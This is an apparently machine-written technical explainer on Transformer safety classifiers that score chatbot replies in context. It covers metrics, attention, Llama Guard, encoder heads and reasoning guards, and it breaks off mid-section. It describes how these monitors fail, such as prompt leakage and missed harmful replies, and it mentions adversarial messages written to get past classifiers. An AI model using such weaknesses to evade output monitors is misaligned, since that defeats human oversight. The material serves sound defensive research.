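# Transformer safety classifiers for dialogue replies, and their use as filters and rewards

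## What a reply-level safety classifier does

A reply-level safety classifier takes a conversation and one candidate reply from a chatbot and returns an estimate, between 0 and 1, of how likely the reply is to be unsafe. Most of these classifiers are now Transformers, the type of neural network that chatbots also use. Developers run a classifier alongside the generator, the model that writes the replies, because the generator can reproduce insults, bad advice and criminal instructions from the large amounts of human text it learned from, and people can't check every reply by hand.

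The score has three main uses. A developer can block or replace a high-scoring reply before the user sees it. Developers can also use the score to select training data, so that a generator learns from fewer unsafe conversations. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own outputs, they can make a low unsafety score part of the reward.

The simplest safety tool is a list of forbidden words, but it catches little. When Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, had crowdworkers write offensive messages, only about 18% of the messages contained a word from a public list of obscenities. The share fell below 3% when the workers were trying to get past a classifier. The field's standard cautionary example is Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft released in March 2016 and soon withdrew after users provoked it into racist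 messages. Within days, the company's head of research apologised for its "offensive and hurtful tweets", as Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*. Early neural classifiers learned mostly from public comments, such as those on Wikipedia's discussion pages. In 2019, Dinan and colleagues, at Facebook AI Research, applied this approach to dialogue with a classifier based on BERT, a Transformer from the year before. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, used a large language model as the classifier after fine-tuning it, which means training it further on labelled examples. Such classifiers are now called guard models. The Qwen Team (2025), in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, released guard models in three sizes for 119 languages and dialects and tested them both as live filters and as a source of reward. By September 2026, Lek,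 Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, had compared their own with twelve guard models from six families.

### A function of context and reply

The classifier takes the context c, which is the conversation before the reply, and the reply r. It computes s(c, r), which estimates the probability that r is unsafe as an answer to c.

A reply-level safety classifier differs from two similar tools. A prompt classifier scores the user's message, often before the generator has written anything. A toxicity detector, of the kind websites use on reader comments, scores a single piece of text without any surrounding conversation. Inan and colleagues objected that the moderation tools of 2023 did not distinguish between risks from the user and risks from the chatbot, although users mostly ask for information and chatbots mostly supply it. In their example, a user asks how to buy a tiger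 in America, which is safe, and the chatbot recommends stealing one from a zoo, which falls under criminal planning. The reverse is also common and happens whenever a chatbot declines a harmful request.

Recent guard models assess prompts and replies separately. *GLiGuard* (2026) treats prompt harmfulness and reply harmfulness as two families of tasks, with separate benchmarks for replies. The Qwen Team's model adds a line to its verdict on a reply stating whether the reply is a refusal, and it applies its "jailbreak" label (for attempts to talk a model out of its rules) only to user messages. *PL-Guard* (2026) is more detailed, with one set of yes-or-no properties for what the user is asking for and another for whether the reply gives concrete harmful steps, refuses, or steers the user towards a safe alternative.

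Even so, a classifier can slip from one task into the other. Lek and colleagues use Bayes' rule to take the verdict apart, and in the form of log-odds their decomposition is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{unsafe}\mid c,r)}{P(\text{safe}\mid c,r)}=\log\frac{p(r\mid c,\text{unsafe})}{p(r\mid c,\text{safe})}+\log\frac{p(c\mid \text{unsafe})}{p(c\mid \text{safe})}+\log\frac{P(\text{unsafe})}{P(\text{safe})}$$

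The first term on the right measures how well the words of the reply fit each verdict, given the context. The middle term depends on the context alone, and the last is the overall frequency of unsafe cases. Harmful requests and harmful replies tend to occur together in training data, so a classifier can do well in training by relying heavily on the middle term. It will then flag a polite refusal because the request was harmful. Lek and colleagues call this prompt leakage, and in their test it changed the verdict in 6% of cases for their own model and in about 30% for WildGuard, a guard model from 2024. Models with separate input templates for prompts and replies largely avoid the problem.

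Hiding the prompt altogether is a poor solution, because the classifier can then miss more harmful replies. In *SEA-SafeguardBench*, a benchmark in English and seven Southeast Asian languages, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) ran Llama Guard 3 on replies with and without the prompt. Without it, the share of safe replies to harmful prompts that the model wrongly flagged fell from 4% to 1%. But the share of harmful replies to harmful prompts that it passed as safe, despite recognising the request as harmful, rose from 16% to 26%. Tasawong and colleagues interpret the shift as a sign of shortcut reasoning. The prompt may also have helped the model overall, since it seems to have prevented more missed harm than it caused false alarms.

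The same model did far worse on harmful replies to safe prompts, as in the tiger case. It misjudged over 99% of those pairs, often by classifying both the prompt and the reply as safe. Part of that figure may be an artefact of the labels. Tasawong and colleagues used a third label, "sensitive", for contested material. For scoring, they counted sensitive prompts as safe and sensitive replies as harmful, which can put borderline pairs in this group.

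The function s(c, r) has no fixed meaning until someone defines "unsafe". Dinan and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether a message would be acceptable in a friendly conversation with a stranger met online. Inan and colleagues wrote a policy with six categories, including sexual content, illegal weapons and self-harm, and put its text in the model's input so that developers can replace it. The Qwen Team lists nine categories and has a middle label, "controversial", for content that some applications would allow and others would not. Tasawong and colleagues' annotators disagreed about whether criticism of Thailand's royal family was safe. Strictly speaking, the policy is a third argument of the function, so comparing two classifiers partly means comparing their policies.

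### Two kinds of unsafety

Some replies, such as threats or calls to violence, are unsafe whatever came before them. In *On the Safety of Conversational Models*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) call this utterance-level unsafety and distinguish it from context-sensitive unsafety, where a reply is harmless alone but unsafe as an answer to its context. Dinan and colleagues had earlier given the example of answering "Should I hurt myself?" with "Yes, you should definitely do it!" The reply is dangerous there, but would be encouraging to someone thinking of learning the piano.

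A reply that is offensive by itself does not count as context-sensitive unsafety, even if the context makes it worse. The two categories therefore never overlap, and a full check has to cover both. Sun and colleagues first ran an ordinary toxicity detector on the reply, then ran their own classifier, which also reads the context, on whatever had passed. No improvement to the toxicity detector could make the second step unnecessary, because a detector that reads only the reply gives it the same score in every conversation, even when it is safe in one and unsafe in another.

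Sun and colleagues divide context-sensitive unsafety into six categories. Three concern harm to the user:

- **Offending the user** covers indirect insults, such as sarcasm or cursing back at a user who was rude first.
- **Ignoring risk** means overlooking a danger to the user's mental or physical health. In their example a user asks whether suicide is the only way out and the chatbot replies that it is a pretty good option.
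- **Unauthorised expertise** is professional advice from a general chatbot with no qualification to give it. Their data concentrate on medicine.

The other categories concern harm to third parties or to society:

- **Agreeing with toxicity** means endorsing a hateful or violent remark that the user has made.
- **Biased opinion** is a negative generalisation about a social group. One user mentions a flight over Cape Verde, and the chatbot bets that the people there are lazy.
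- **Continuing a sensitive topic** means taking a side on a divisive subject that the user has raised, for instance by giving an opinion of a politician.

The accompanying dataset, DiaSafety, contains about 11,500 labelled context-reply pairs. It has none for the last category, because Sun and colleagues found that ideas of what counts as sensitive vary too much between regions, cultures and individuals.

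The taxonomy is dated in places. It describes the failings of small-talk chatbots and has no category for help with weapons or fraud, which are central to the policies of guard models. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that it also omits leaks of private information. The unauthorised expertise category fits awkwardly, since medical advice is usually recognisable from the reply alone, and their classifier found it nearly as well without the context. The category for ignoring risk has dated less. The Llama Guard policy turns it into a rule: when a user expresses an intention to self-harm, any reply that does not provide links to suitable health resources is inappropriate, even if it is entirely supportive.

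### Counting the errors

To measure a classifier, a developer needs a set of replies with trusted labels and a threshold, the score above which a reply counts as unsafe. Suppose the set has 1,000 replies, of which 100 are unsafe. (The numbers are invented, but Dinan and colleagues used the same ratio of nine safe examples to one offensive.) A classifier might produce these counts:

| | Flagged as unsafe | Passed as safe | Total |
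|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unsafe replies | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Safe replies | 40 | 860 | 900 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

Suppose a classifier checks 1,000 replies, 100 of them unsafe, and flags 120, of which 80 are unsafe. Recall is the share of unsafe replies that it flags, 80 of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged replies that are unsafe, 80 of 120, or 67%. The false positive rate is the share of safe replies that it flags, 40 of 900, or 4.4%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR/(P + R), or 73%. The harmonic mean stays near the lower of its two inputs, so a classifier that flagged all 1,000 replies would have an F1 of only 18%, with perfect recall but 10% precision.

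Accuracy is misleading when unsafe replies are rare. The classifier in the table is right 94% of the time, but a program that passed every reply would be right 90% of the time and catch nothing. Weighted F1 can mislead in a similar way, because it averages the F1 scores of the safe and unsafe classes in proportion to their size. Dinan and colleagues compared their BERT classifier with fastText, a much simpler method that averages word vectors, on Wikipedia comments. Their weighted F1 scores were close, at 96.7% for BERT and 94.8% for fastText. Dinan and colleagues preferred F1 on the offensive class, where BERT scored 83.4% and fastText scored 71.4%.

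Precision also depends on how common unsafe replies are, so precision measured on a test set can be very misleading. If the recall and false positive rate stayed as in the table but only one reply in 1,000 were unsafe, the classifier would correctly flag 80 out of 100,000 replies and wrongly flag about 4,440. Its precision would drop from 67% to under 2%. A developer who expects few unsafe replies should therefore examine the false positive rate closely. Some tests measure it alone by using only harmless material. Lek and colleagues ran guard models on PHTest, a collection of harmless user prompts that look alarming, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. WildGuard wrongly flagged 23% of them, and the smaller of two Granite Guardian models flagged 72%. These are error rates on prompts, and the rates on replies may differ.

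All these figures change with the threshold. Many papers therefore also report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises precision and recall over every threshold and so measures how well a classifier ranks unsafe items above safe ones. The classifier with the highest AUPRC may not have the highest F1 at a given threshold. In Lek and colleagues' comparison, the largest Qwen3Guard model has the highest average AUPRC (94.1, against 92.7 for their own model), but their model has the higher average F1 at a threshold of 0.5 (84.9 against 82.8).

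Comparing scores across papers requires even more caution. Lek and colleagues report an F1 of 88.6 for Llama Guard 3 on replies from SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset. The Qwen Team reports 45.2 for the same model on a benchmark it also calls SafeRLHF. On BeaverTails, another set of replies, the two papers' scores are nearly identical, at 67.8 and 67.9. The SafeRLHF scores most likely differ because the teams used different versions or selections of the dataset, or converted its labels differently.

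## Why Transformers are used to judge a reply in its context

The reply "Yes, you should definitely do it!" is unsafe when it answers the question "Should I hurt myself?" To catch this kind of context-sensitive unsafety, a classifier has to interpret the two messages together. Transformers can do this through self-attention, which changes the representation of each word according to the other words in the input.

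### How a word in the reply draws on the question

The classifier joins the context and the reply into one sequence and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token starts as a vector, a list of learned numbers. (The BERT model that Dinan and colleagues used has 768 numbers per token.) An attention layer multiplies each vector by three learned matrices to produce a query q, a key k and a value v. It then compares the query of token i with the key of every token j:

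$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l}\exp(q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt{d})},\qquad z_i=\sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j$$

The dot product of a query and a key is large when the two vectors point in similar directions. Dividing by the square root of d, the length of the query vector, keeps the scores from growing with that length. The exponentials and the sum below them, together called the softmax, turn the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The output for token i is then an average of all the values, with weights that depend on what the tokens are. For the whole sequence at once, with the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices, the formula is

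$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

In the dangerous reply, the token "it" might have scaled scores of 3 for "hurt", 1 for "myself", and 0 each for "should" and "I". (These numbers are invented and omit the rest of the sequence.) The exponentials of these scores are 20.1, 2.7, 1 and 1, and dividing by their sum gives weights of about 81%, 11%, 4% and 4%. The output for "it" therefore consists mostly of the value of "hurt". If the user had asked about learning the piano, the same calculation could have given most of the weight to "learn".

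The layer adds this output to the token's previous vector, and a small network processes the result. In a later layer, "yes" can draw on "it", which now carries information about hurting, so a single vector can represent both the agreement and what is agreed to. BERT's base version has 12 such layers, each with 12 sets of matrices, called heads, which can learn different relations. The mechanism allows a model to link "yes" to hurting in this way, but nobody assigns a head to pronouns, and a trained model may solve the problem differently.

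In both main kinds of Transformer, the tokens of a reply can attend to its context. In an encoder such as BERT, every token can attend to every other token. In a decoder, the kind that chat models use, a token can attend only to earlier tokens, but for a reply these include the whole context.

### What an average of word vectors loses

The fastText classifier that Dinan and colleagues compared with BERT averages the word vectors and applies one linear layer. If x stands for a word's vector and w for the learned weights, its score before the final conversion to a probability is

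$$w\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i+b=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w\cdot x_i+b$$

On the right-hand side, each word adds a fixed amount to the score, whatever the other words are. Suppose a user asks either "Should I hurt myself?" or "Should I get help?", and the chatbot answers "yes" or "no". The conversation is unsafe if the chatbot answers "yes" to the first question or "no" to the second, and safe otherwise. The two unsafe conversations together contain the same words as the two safe ones, and all four have the same length. The unsafe pair therefore has the same total score as the safe pair, so no threshold can have both unsafe conversations above it and both safe ones below.

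Averaging word vectors also discards who said what. A user's insult followed by a chatbot's apology has the same average as a user's apology followed by a chatbot's insult. Self-attention by itself also ignores word order, so Transformers need position information, which BERT supplies by adding a learned position vector to each token's vector.

Dinan and colleagues' results in 2019 fit this account. On single Wikipedia comments, where there is no context to use, BERT already had a clear lead over fastText. They then tested both on replies that crowdworkers had written to be offensive as continuations of a friendly chat. The table gives F1 on the offensive class, averaged over five training runs:

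| Classifier | Reply only | With context |
|---|---:|---:|
| fastText | 37.1 | 23.6 |
| BERT | 56.8 | 60.5 |
| BERT with segment embeddings | 59.0 | 66.4 |

Context raised BERT's score but lowered fastText's. With one offensive reply in ten, a program that flagged everything would score about 18, and fastText with context did not do much better. Dinan and colleagues think its averaged representation was probably too simple to use the context. One of their examples suggests how this happens. A speaker says that they love to read, and the partner answers "reading the menu doesnt count". The reply has 5 words and the preceding chat has 37, so the reply supplies 12% of the average. The other 88% comes from harmless small talk, and the safe examples came with small talk from the same collection.

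The test was somewhat biased in favour of using context. The crowdworkers had to get their messages past two earlier BERT classifiers that read only the reply, so replies that were easy to catch without context were less likely to enter the data.

### Marking which words belong to the reply

Segment embeddings are learned vectors that tell BERT which part of the input a token belongs to. There are two of them. Dinan and colleagues added one to every token of the conversation history and the other to every token of the last message, so that the input vector for a token became

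$$x_i=e_{\text{word}}+e_{\text{position}}+e_{\text{segment}}$$

The attention layer computes queries and keys from this sum, so its weights can depend on the segment as well as the word. A head could learn to connect reply tokens specifically with context tokens. The classifier could also learn to treat the chatbot's own insult differently from the same insult quoted from the user's message.

With these markers, context raised BERT's F1 by 7.4 points, compared with 3.7 without them. Some of this difference could be chance, because the two versions of BERT differed by 2.2 points even when the input was the reply alone and the markers had nothing to separate. With context they differed by 5.9 points, well over twice as much, so the markers probably did help.

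Part of the benefit may come from BERT's earlier training. BERT's creators had trained it to predict whether one passage followed another in a text, using the same two vectors to mark the passages. Dinan and colleagues copied that arrangement, so their classifier used an input format that BERT had already been trained on. A classifier can also mark the boundary in other ways, such as the separator token that Sun and colleagues put between context and reply.

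### What pretraining adds when labels are scarce

Pretraining is training on large amounts of unlabelled text before a model is adapted to a task. BERT learned mainly by predicting hidden words in ordinary passages. This often requires information from elsewhere in the passage, so the model can learn to connect a pronoun with its referent, or an answer with its question, before it sees any safety labels.

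Pretraining matters because labelled conversations are scarce. Dinan and colleagues' multi-turn training set had 2,400 offensive replies, and Sun and colleagues' entire DiaSafety dataset has 5,181 unsafe ones. BERT's base version has about 110 million parameters, and a network of that size could hardly learn both English and a safety policy from a few thousand examples. In a pretrained model, only the final layer starts untrained, and it needs about 1,500 weights to turn 768 numbers into a two-way verdict. The labelled examples are used to train that layer and adjust the rest of the network.

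Neither group trained the same Transformer from random starting weights, so their results don't measure how much pretraining contributed. fastText also used pretraining, since its word vectors came from a large Wikipedia corpus. But those vectors give each word one fixed meaning, whereas BERT also learns during pretraining how words affect each other.

### Using the context and ignoring it

A second test of context used DiaSafety, whose replies annotators had judged harmless by themselves. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 12-layer encoder similar to BERT, to classify replies as safe or as one of five context-sensitive unsafe types. Including the context raised the average F1 over these classes from 70.6 to 84.0. F1 rose from 63.0 to 85.2 for replies that offend the user and from 59.2 to 77.2 for replies that ignore a risk.

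The 13.4-point gap probably overstates how much context helps a classifier tell safe replies from unsafe ones. The classifier also had to name the type of harm, which the context can reveal directly. For example, a medical question suggests that the harm is unauthorised expertise. F1 on the safe class, which depends only on separating safe replies from unsafe ones, rose by only 5.6 points, from 81.2 to 86.8.

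The score of 70.6 is also surprisingly high for a classifier that could not see the context that decides the label. One likely reason is how the dataset was built. For the category of agreeing with toxicity, Sun and colleagues collected toxic remarks and labelled the replies largely by whether they expressed agreement. "I agree" is therefore a strong sign of an unsafe reply in this dataset, although it is harmless in most conversations. F1 in that category was 80.9 even without the context.

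Existing detectors did far worse on DiaSafety. Sun and colleagues tested two toxicity detectors, the open-source Detoxify and Google's Perspective API, on the reply alone and on the reply with its context. They also tested two classifiers built to read context, Dinan and colleagues' from 2019 and Bot-Adversarial Dialogue from 2021. The last column averages the F1 scores of the safe and unsafe classes, and random guessing scores 50.8.

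| Detector | Input | Unsafe replies flagged | Safe replies flagged | Average F1 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Detoxify | Reply | 5.3% | 2.3% | 40.1 |
| Detoxify | Context and reply | 58.5% | 39.8% | 59.3 |
| Perspective API | Reply | 6.3% | 3.3% | 40.8 |
| Perspective API | Context and reply | 62.3% | 45.1% | 58.3 |
| 2019 dialogue classifier | Context and reply | 55.9% | 37.3% | 59.3 |
| 2021 dialogue classifier | Context and reply | 58.3% | 25.5% | 66.5 |
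| RoBERTa trained on DiaSafety | Context and reply | 85.8% | 14.1% | 85.7 |

Detoxify failed on the reply alone partly because Sun and colleagues had already used it to remove overtly toxic replies from the dataset. With context, it flagged many more unsafe replies but also wrongly flagged 40% of the safe ones, most likely because it was reacting to toxic words in the user's message. The 2019 classifier, which was trained on conversations, reached the same average F1 as Detoxify with context.

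Sun and colleagues suggest that training data taught the context-aware classifiers to ignore context. Many unsafe replies in those data are overtly offensive, so a classifier can label them correctly from the reply alone. Its training error on those examples is then small, so further training on them does little to teach it the harder task of relating the reply to the question. The 2019 training data are consistent with this idea. Dinan and colleagues trained on about 115,000 Wikipedia comments and 48,000 single messages, all without context, and 24,000 conversations.

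The hypothesis is plausible but untested, because Sun and colleagues did not retrain with different shares of overt examples. Different definitions of unsafe could also explain much of the failure. The 2019 classifier learned what would be unacceptable in a friendly chat with a stranger, and medical advice from an unqualified chatbot is not obviously unacceptable by that standard. To allow for this, Sun and colleagues used a separate medical-topic detector on the medical cases, but the 2021 classifier's average F1 then fell from 66.5 to 61.7. The topic detector also flagged safe replies, such as a suggestion to see a doctor.

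A classifier first trained on overt toxicity can still learn to use context. After fine-tuning on DiaSafety, Detoxify reached an average F1 of 79.9, compared with 85.7 for the classifier that Sun and colleagues built from ordinary RoBERTa. They attribute the gap to Detoxify's earlier toxicity training, but their classifier also benefited from combining five separately trained models. That design scored about three points higher than a single model at naming the type of harm.

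The opposite mistake is prompt leakage, in which a guard relies on the context and neglects the reply. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) tested for this in *HaloGuard 2.0* with pairs of replies to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe. The first version of their guard handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly, because it had learned to judge mostly the prompt. Self-attention gives a classifier access to both the prompt and the reply, but its training examples determine which it uses.

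### Whether the architecture itself deserves the credit

The 2019 comparison does not isolate the effect of attention, because BERT also differs from fastText in its pretraining and in having a deep network instead of a single linear layer. The best way to isolate it would be to compare a Transformer with another network of the same size, pretrained on the same text and fine-tuned on the same labels. Dinan and colleagues had only a partial substitute, another group's published result for a recurrent network on a similar split of the Wikipedia comments. Its weighted F1 of 95.4 was between those of fastText and BERT, but the network was not pretrained in the way BERT was.

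A recurrent network processes tokens in order and updates a fixed-size state after each one. It therefore preserves word order and can, in principle, relate a reply to a question. But it must compress the question into its state before it reads the reply, whereas attention can return to any earlier token. A recurrent network's computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, while full attention compares every pair of tokens. Several guards from 2025 and 2026 use recurrent parts, and their results give mixed evidence about the choice of architecture.

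Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, fine-tuned Mamba-130M, a modern recurrent-style model with 130 million parameters, to detect jailbreak attempts. On prompts from familiar sources, its F1 was 96.0, close to those of two Transformers, DeBERTa-v3 (96.3) and the much larger Gemma-2-2B (97.4). On prompts from five other sources, Mamba scored 98.1, DeBERTa 64.5 and Gemma 79.5. Mamba's lead is weak evidence, because 97% of those prompts were malicious and a program that flagged everything would have scored 98.5. Mamba's reported precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about 41 of the 100 harmless prompts. The training was also unequal, because Majhi and colleagues updated all of Mamba's weights on much broader data but trained only small add-on matrices for the Transformers. Finally, the test used only prompts, so no model had to relate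 a reply to its context.

HaloGuard 2.0 judges replies with a hybrid model. It is built on Qwen3.5-0.8B, in which 18 of the 24 layers are recurrent and the other 6 use full attention. The finished guard averaged an F1 of 83.6 on six English benchmarks, level with Qwen3Guard models five to ten times its size. A hybrid can evidently support a competitive guard, but the result is weak evidence of whether recurrence helped. Before a second round of training on corrective examples, the same architecture scored 72.8, well below the 78.8 of the smallest Qwen3Guard model that also scores a reply while it is being written. Lenin and colleagues designed the corrective examples partly from the guard's errors on the same six benchmarks, although they screened out copies of the test items. They also chose the guard's thresholds on those benchmarks. When they instead chose the thresholds on one half of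 each benchmark and tested on the other, the average fell to 83.3.

The hybrid design also complicated training. Developers often pack several short conversations into one long sequence to save computing time, and they can stop attention from crossing the boundaries between conversations. But the recurrent layers carried state from one conversation into the next, so Lenin and colleagues trained without packing.

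*PGuard* (2026) provides a cleaner comparison. A team at Alibaba attached small safety modules to chat models whose own weights stayed fixed. One module scored each token position independently, while another passed information from token to token through a gated recurrent unit, an older type of recurrent network. With Qwen3-8B, a Transformer, as the chat model, the recurrent module raised average F1 on eight sets of replies from 81.5 to 84.5. With Qwen3.5-9B, it raised the average from 79.5 to 86.0. Recurrence supplemented attention in these tests, since the chat model had already processed the whole conversation before the module received its vectors. The recurrent module also took its starting state from an attention-weighted summary of the user's query. A third module, which combined running averages with attention, did better than the recurrent one on Qwen3-8B (85.8) and worse on Qwen3.5-9B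 (83.3).

None of these comparisons establishes that a reply-level classifier has to be a Transformer, but there is a practical reason to use one. The strongest pretrained language models available to developers have mostly been Transformers, and a developer who fine-tunes one gets its knowledge of language along with its architecture. Even a guard that models text in an unusual way can still be a Transformer. Lek and colleagues built theirs on LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a Transformer that generates text by filling in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right.

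## Encoder classifiers, generative guard models and reasoning guards

A developer can get a safety score from a pretrained Transformer in several ways. An encoder can end in a small layer that outputs one number per class. A chat model can write its verdict as a word, and the probability of that word can serve as the score. Some newer guards explain how the policy applies before giving a verdict. All of these designs score a finished reply. Scoring a reply token by token, as the generator writes it, requires different output layers or probes.

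### An encoder with a classification head

BERT's input begins with a classification token, a special symbol that stands for no word. Through self-attention, this token's vector can gather information from the whole context and reply. After the last layer, the classifier keeps only that vector, h, and passes it to the classification head. The head multiplies h by a matrix W, which has one row of learned weights per class, and adds a bias b for each class:

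$$z=Wh+b,\qquad s(c,r)=\frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}}+e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}$$

The two values in z, known as logits, can be any size. The softmax on the right converts them into probabilities.

Training compares these probabilities with human labels using the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability the classifier gave the correct class. An unsafe reply with a score of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, while one with a score of 0.1 has a loss of 2.30. The correction to each logit is proportional to the gap between its probability and its label (1 for the correct class and 0 for the other). This gap is 0.1 in the first case and 0.9 in the second, so confident mistakes have the most influence on the weights, both in the head and in the encoder below it.

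To cover several categories of harm, the developer adds rows to W. A softmax over the categories forces their probabilities to sum to 1, so a reply that is both hateful and a plan for a crime can't score close to 1 on both. Applying a sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), to each logit z separately avoids this and lets each category have its own probability and threshold.

This calculation does not use the written policy. As OpenAI explains in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), a traditional classifier has to infer the policy from examples that people labelled under it. If the policy changes, the developer needs new labels and has to retrain the classifier.

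A larger encoder may not perform much better. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) pretrained encoders with 256 million and 622 million parameters on Reddit discussions, then fine-tuned both on the same safety data. The table shows their F1 on the unsafe class for four test sets. People wrote the adversarial messages to fool earlier classifiers. In the chatbot conversations, people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply.

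| Parameters | Chatbot conversations in training | Wikipedia comments | Ordinary offensive messages | Adversarial messages | Chatbot conversations | Average |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 256M | No | 85.0 | 90.7 | 80.4 | 61.0 | 79.3 |
| 622M | No | 84.8 | 95.1 | 85.9 | 60.7 | 81.6 |
| 622M | Yes | 83.3 | 93.6 | 83.9 | 80.8 | 85.4 |

The larger model raised the average by only 2.3 points, and the whole gain came from two sets of single messages. It did no better on chatbot conversations, the set closest to real use. Training on similar conversations raised the score on that set by 20 points with no increase in model size. Some of that gain must be due to the training and test conversations coming from the same collection effort.

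Pretraining also seems to have mattered more than size. The 256M encoder beat Dinan and colleagues' single-message BERT classifier, which had the same safety training data, by 7 points on Wikipedia comments and almost 13 on adversarial messages. Xu and colleagues think pretraining on Reddit was the likely reason.

*GLiGuard*, from Fastino Labs, is a more flexible encoder. Its input lists the names of the tasks and labels before the text to be judged, with a marker token before each label. The encoder processes everything together, so the vector at each marker depends on the wording of that label, the other labels and the conversation. A small network shared by all the labels turns each marker's vector into a logit. *GLiGuard* applies a softmax to the safe and unsafe labels and separate sigmoids to its 14 harm categories, in a single pass. Developers can choose which of the supported tasks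 and labels to include, but this gives them less freedom than writing a new policy would.

### Llama Guard: a verdict in one word

Llama Guard has no separate classification head. Inan and colleagues started from Llama 2, a decoder with 7 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it to answer a written question. The input has four parts:

- an instruction to check either the user's messages or the chatbot's
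- the policy, as numbered categories with descriptions of what is and isn't acceptable
- the conversation, which can have one or several turns
- the required format of the answer.

The model's first output token must be "safe" or "unsafe". If it is "unsafe", a second line lists the categories the message violates. For the reply in the tiger example, the correct output is "unsafe" followed by the number for criminal planning.

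A developer can get a score from the first token without generating the rest. Like any language model, Llama Guard computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary before it writes one. Suppose the logit is 2.0 for "unsafe" and 0.5 for "safe". (The numbers are invented.) If the other tokens have negligible probability, as they should after this fine-tuning, the score is

$$s(c,r)=\frac{e^{2.0}}{e^{2.0}+e^{0.5}}=\frac{7.39}{7.39+1.65}\approx 0.82$$

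Only the difference between the two logits matters, so logits of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same result. The developer would flag this reply at a threshold of 0.5 and pass it at a threshold of 0.9. Letting the model write the more likely of the two words is equivalent to using a threshold of 0.5.

The calculation is the same as in an encoder's head. In a decoder of this type, each token's logit is the dot product of a learned weight vector with the final vector h, so the score is

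$$s(c,r)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_{\text{unsafe}}-w_{\text{safe}})\cdot h}}$$

A generative guard model's weights for "safe" and "unsafe" already reflect how people use those words, because the model learned them in pretraining, whereas an encoder's head starts from random weights. The vector h also depends on the text of the policy, so changing the policy in the input can change the verdict.

The same model can classify both user prompts and agent replies. Inan and colleagues switched it from replies to prompts by changing the instruction to name the user instead of the agent. The weights stayed the same, but the model had to learn from its training data to treat the two tasks differently.

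Those data consisted of 13,997 pairs of prompts and replies. Inan and colleagues took the opening messages from conversations that Anthropic had collected for research on harmlessness, and had a Llama model write new replies, some cooperative and some refusals. Meta's red team, which probes models for failures, labelled the prompt and the reply separately, so a refused request could be labelled as an unsafe prompt with a safe reply. Three quarters of the pairs, about 10,500, were used for training.

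The categories were very uneven in size, with 4,292 replies under criminal planning and only 96 under suicide and self-harm. Llama Guard's AUPRC for self-harm replies was 94.3, but a random quarter of the data was held out for testing, so that figure is based on roughly 24 unsafe replies.

### Teaching the model to follow the policy in its input

Inan and colleagues varied the policy text between training examples so that Llama Guard would not learn to ignore it. If every example had included the same six categories, the conversation alone would have been enough to predict every label.

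In some examples they deleted random categories from the policy that the message did not violate and kept the original label. In others they deleted every category it did violate and changed the label to "safe". For instance, the tiger reply is unsafe under a policy that covers criminal planning but safe under one that covers only sexual content and weapons. The second type is the important one because it shows the model the same conversation with a different correct answer.

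They also shuffled the category numbers so that the model had to look up the number in the input. Without shuffling, it could have memorised that category 3 always meant criminal planning, and would then have given the wrong number under a policy with a different order.

Llama Guard can follow a policy it did not see in training, but supplying one improved its measured performance only modestly. Inan and colleagues tested it on user prompts that OpenAI had labelled under its own rules. With Llama Guard's original categories, AUPRC was 83.7. Substituting OpenAI's categories raised it to 84.7, and adding descriptions with two to four examples per category helped more, raising it to 87.2. OpenAI's own moderation service scored 85.6.

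For replies, the main evidence comes from Meta's own test set, where Llama Guard's AUPRC was 95.3, against 76.9 for OpenAI's service and 69.9 for the Perspective API. The comparison favours Llama Guard because the test labels followed its policy, while the other two tools were built for different policies. The result shows that a 7-billion-parameter model can learn a policy well from about 10,000 examples, but it is poor evidence that Llama Guard would be better under another policy.

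Developers can also adapt Llama Guard by training it further. Inan and colleagues fine-tuned it on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts. With a fifth of the training data, it matched ordinary Llama 2 trained on the full set.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Llama Guard must compute its verdict in the single pass that produces its first token. A reasoning guard first generates intermediate text, which becomes part of the input for the verdict. In principle, this lets it check an unfamiliar case against each category in turn.

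*RSafe* (Zheng, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants to live in an abandoned ski lodge without paying rent or being noticed. ShieldGemma, a Google guard model, failed to flag the message. Its training covered four categories (dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material), and none of them clearly covers squatting.

RSafe starts from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general chat model. Its input contains the safety categories and an instruction to reason step by step before giving a final "safe" or "unsafe". Zheng and colleagues did not supply any model reasoning for it to imitate. They used reinforcement learning on about 10,000 labelled examples, with the reward

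$$\rho=\alpha f+(1-\alpha)a$$

The format reward f is 1 if the output has a marked reasoning section followed by a final answer, and 0 otherwise. The accuracy reward a is 1 if the format is correct and the verdict matches the label, and 0 otherwise. The constant α sets the balance between the two. If α were 0.2, a well-formed output would get a reward of 1 with the correct verdict and 0.2 with the wrong one, and a malformed output would get 0.

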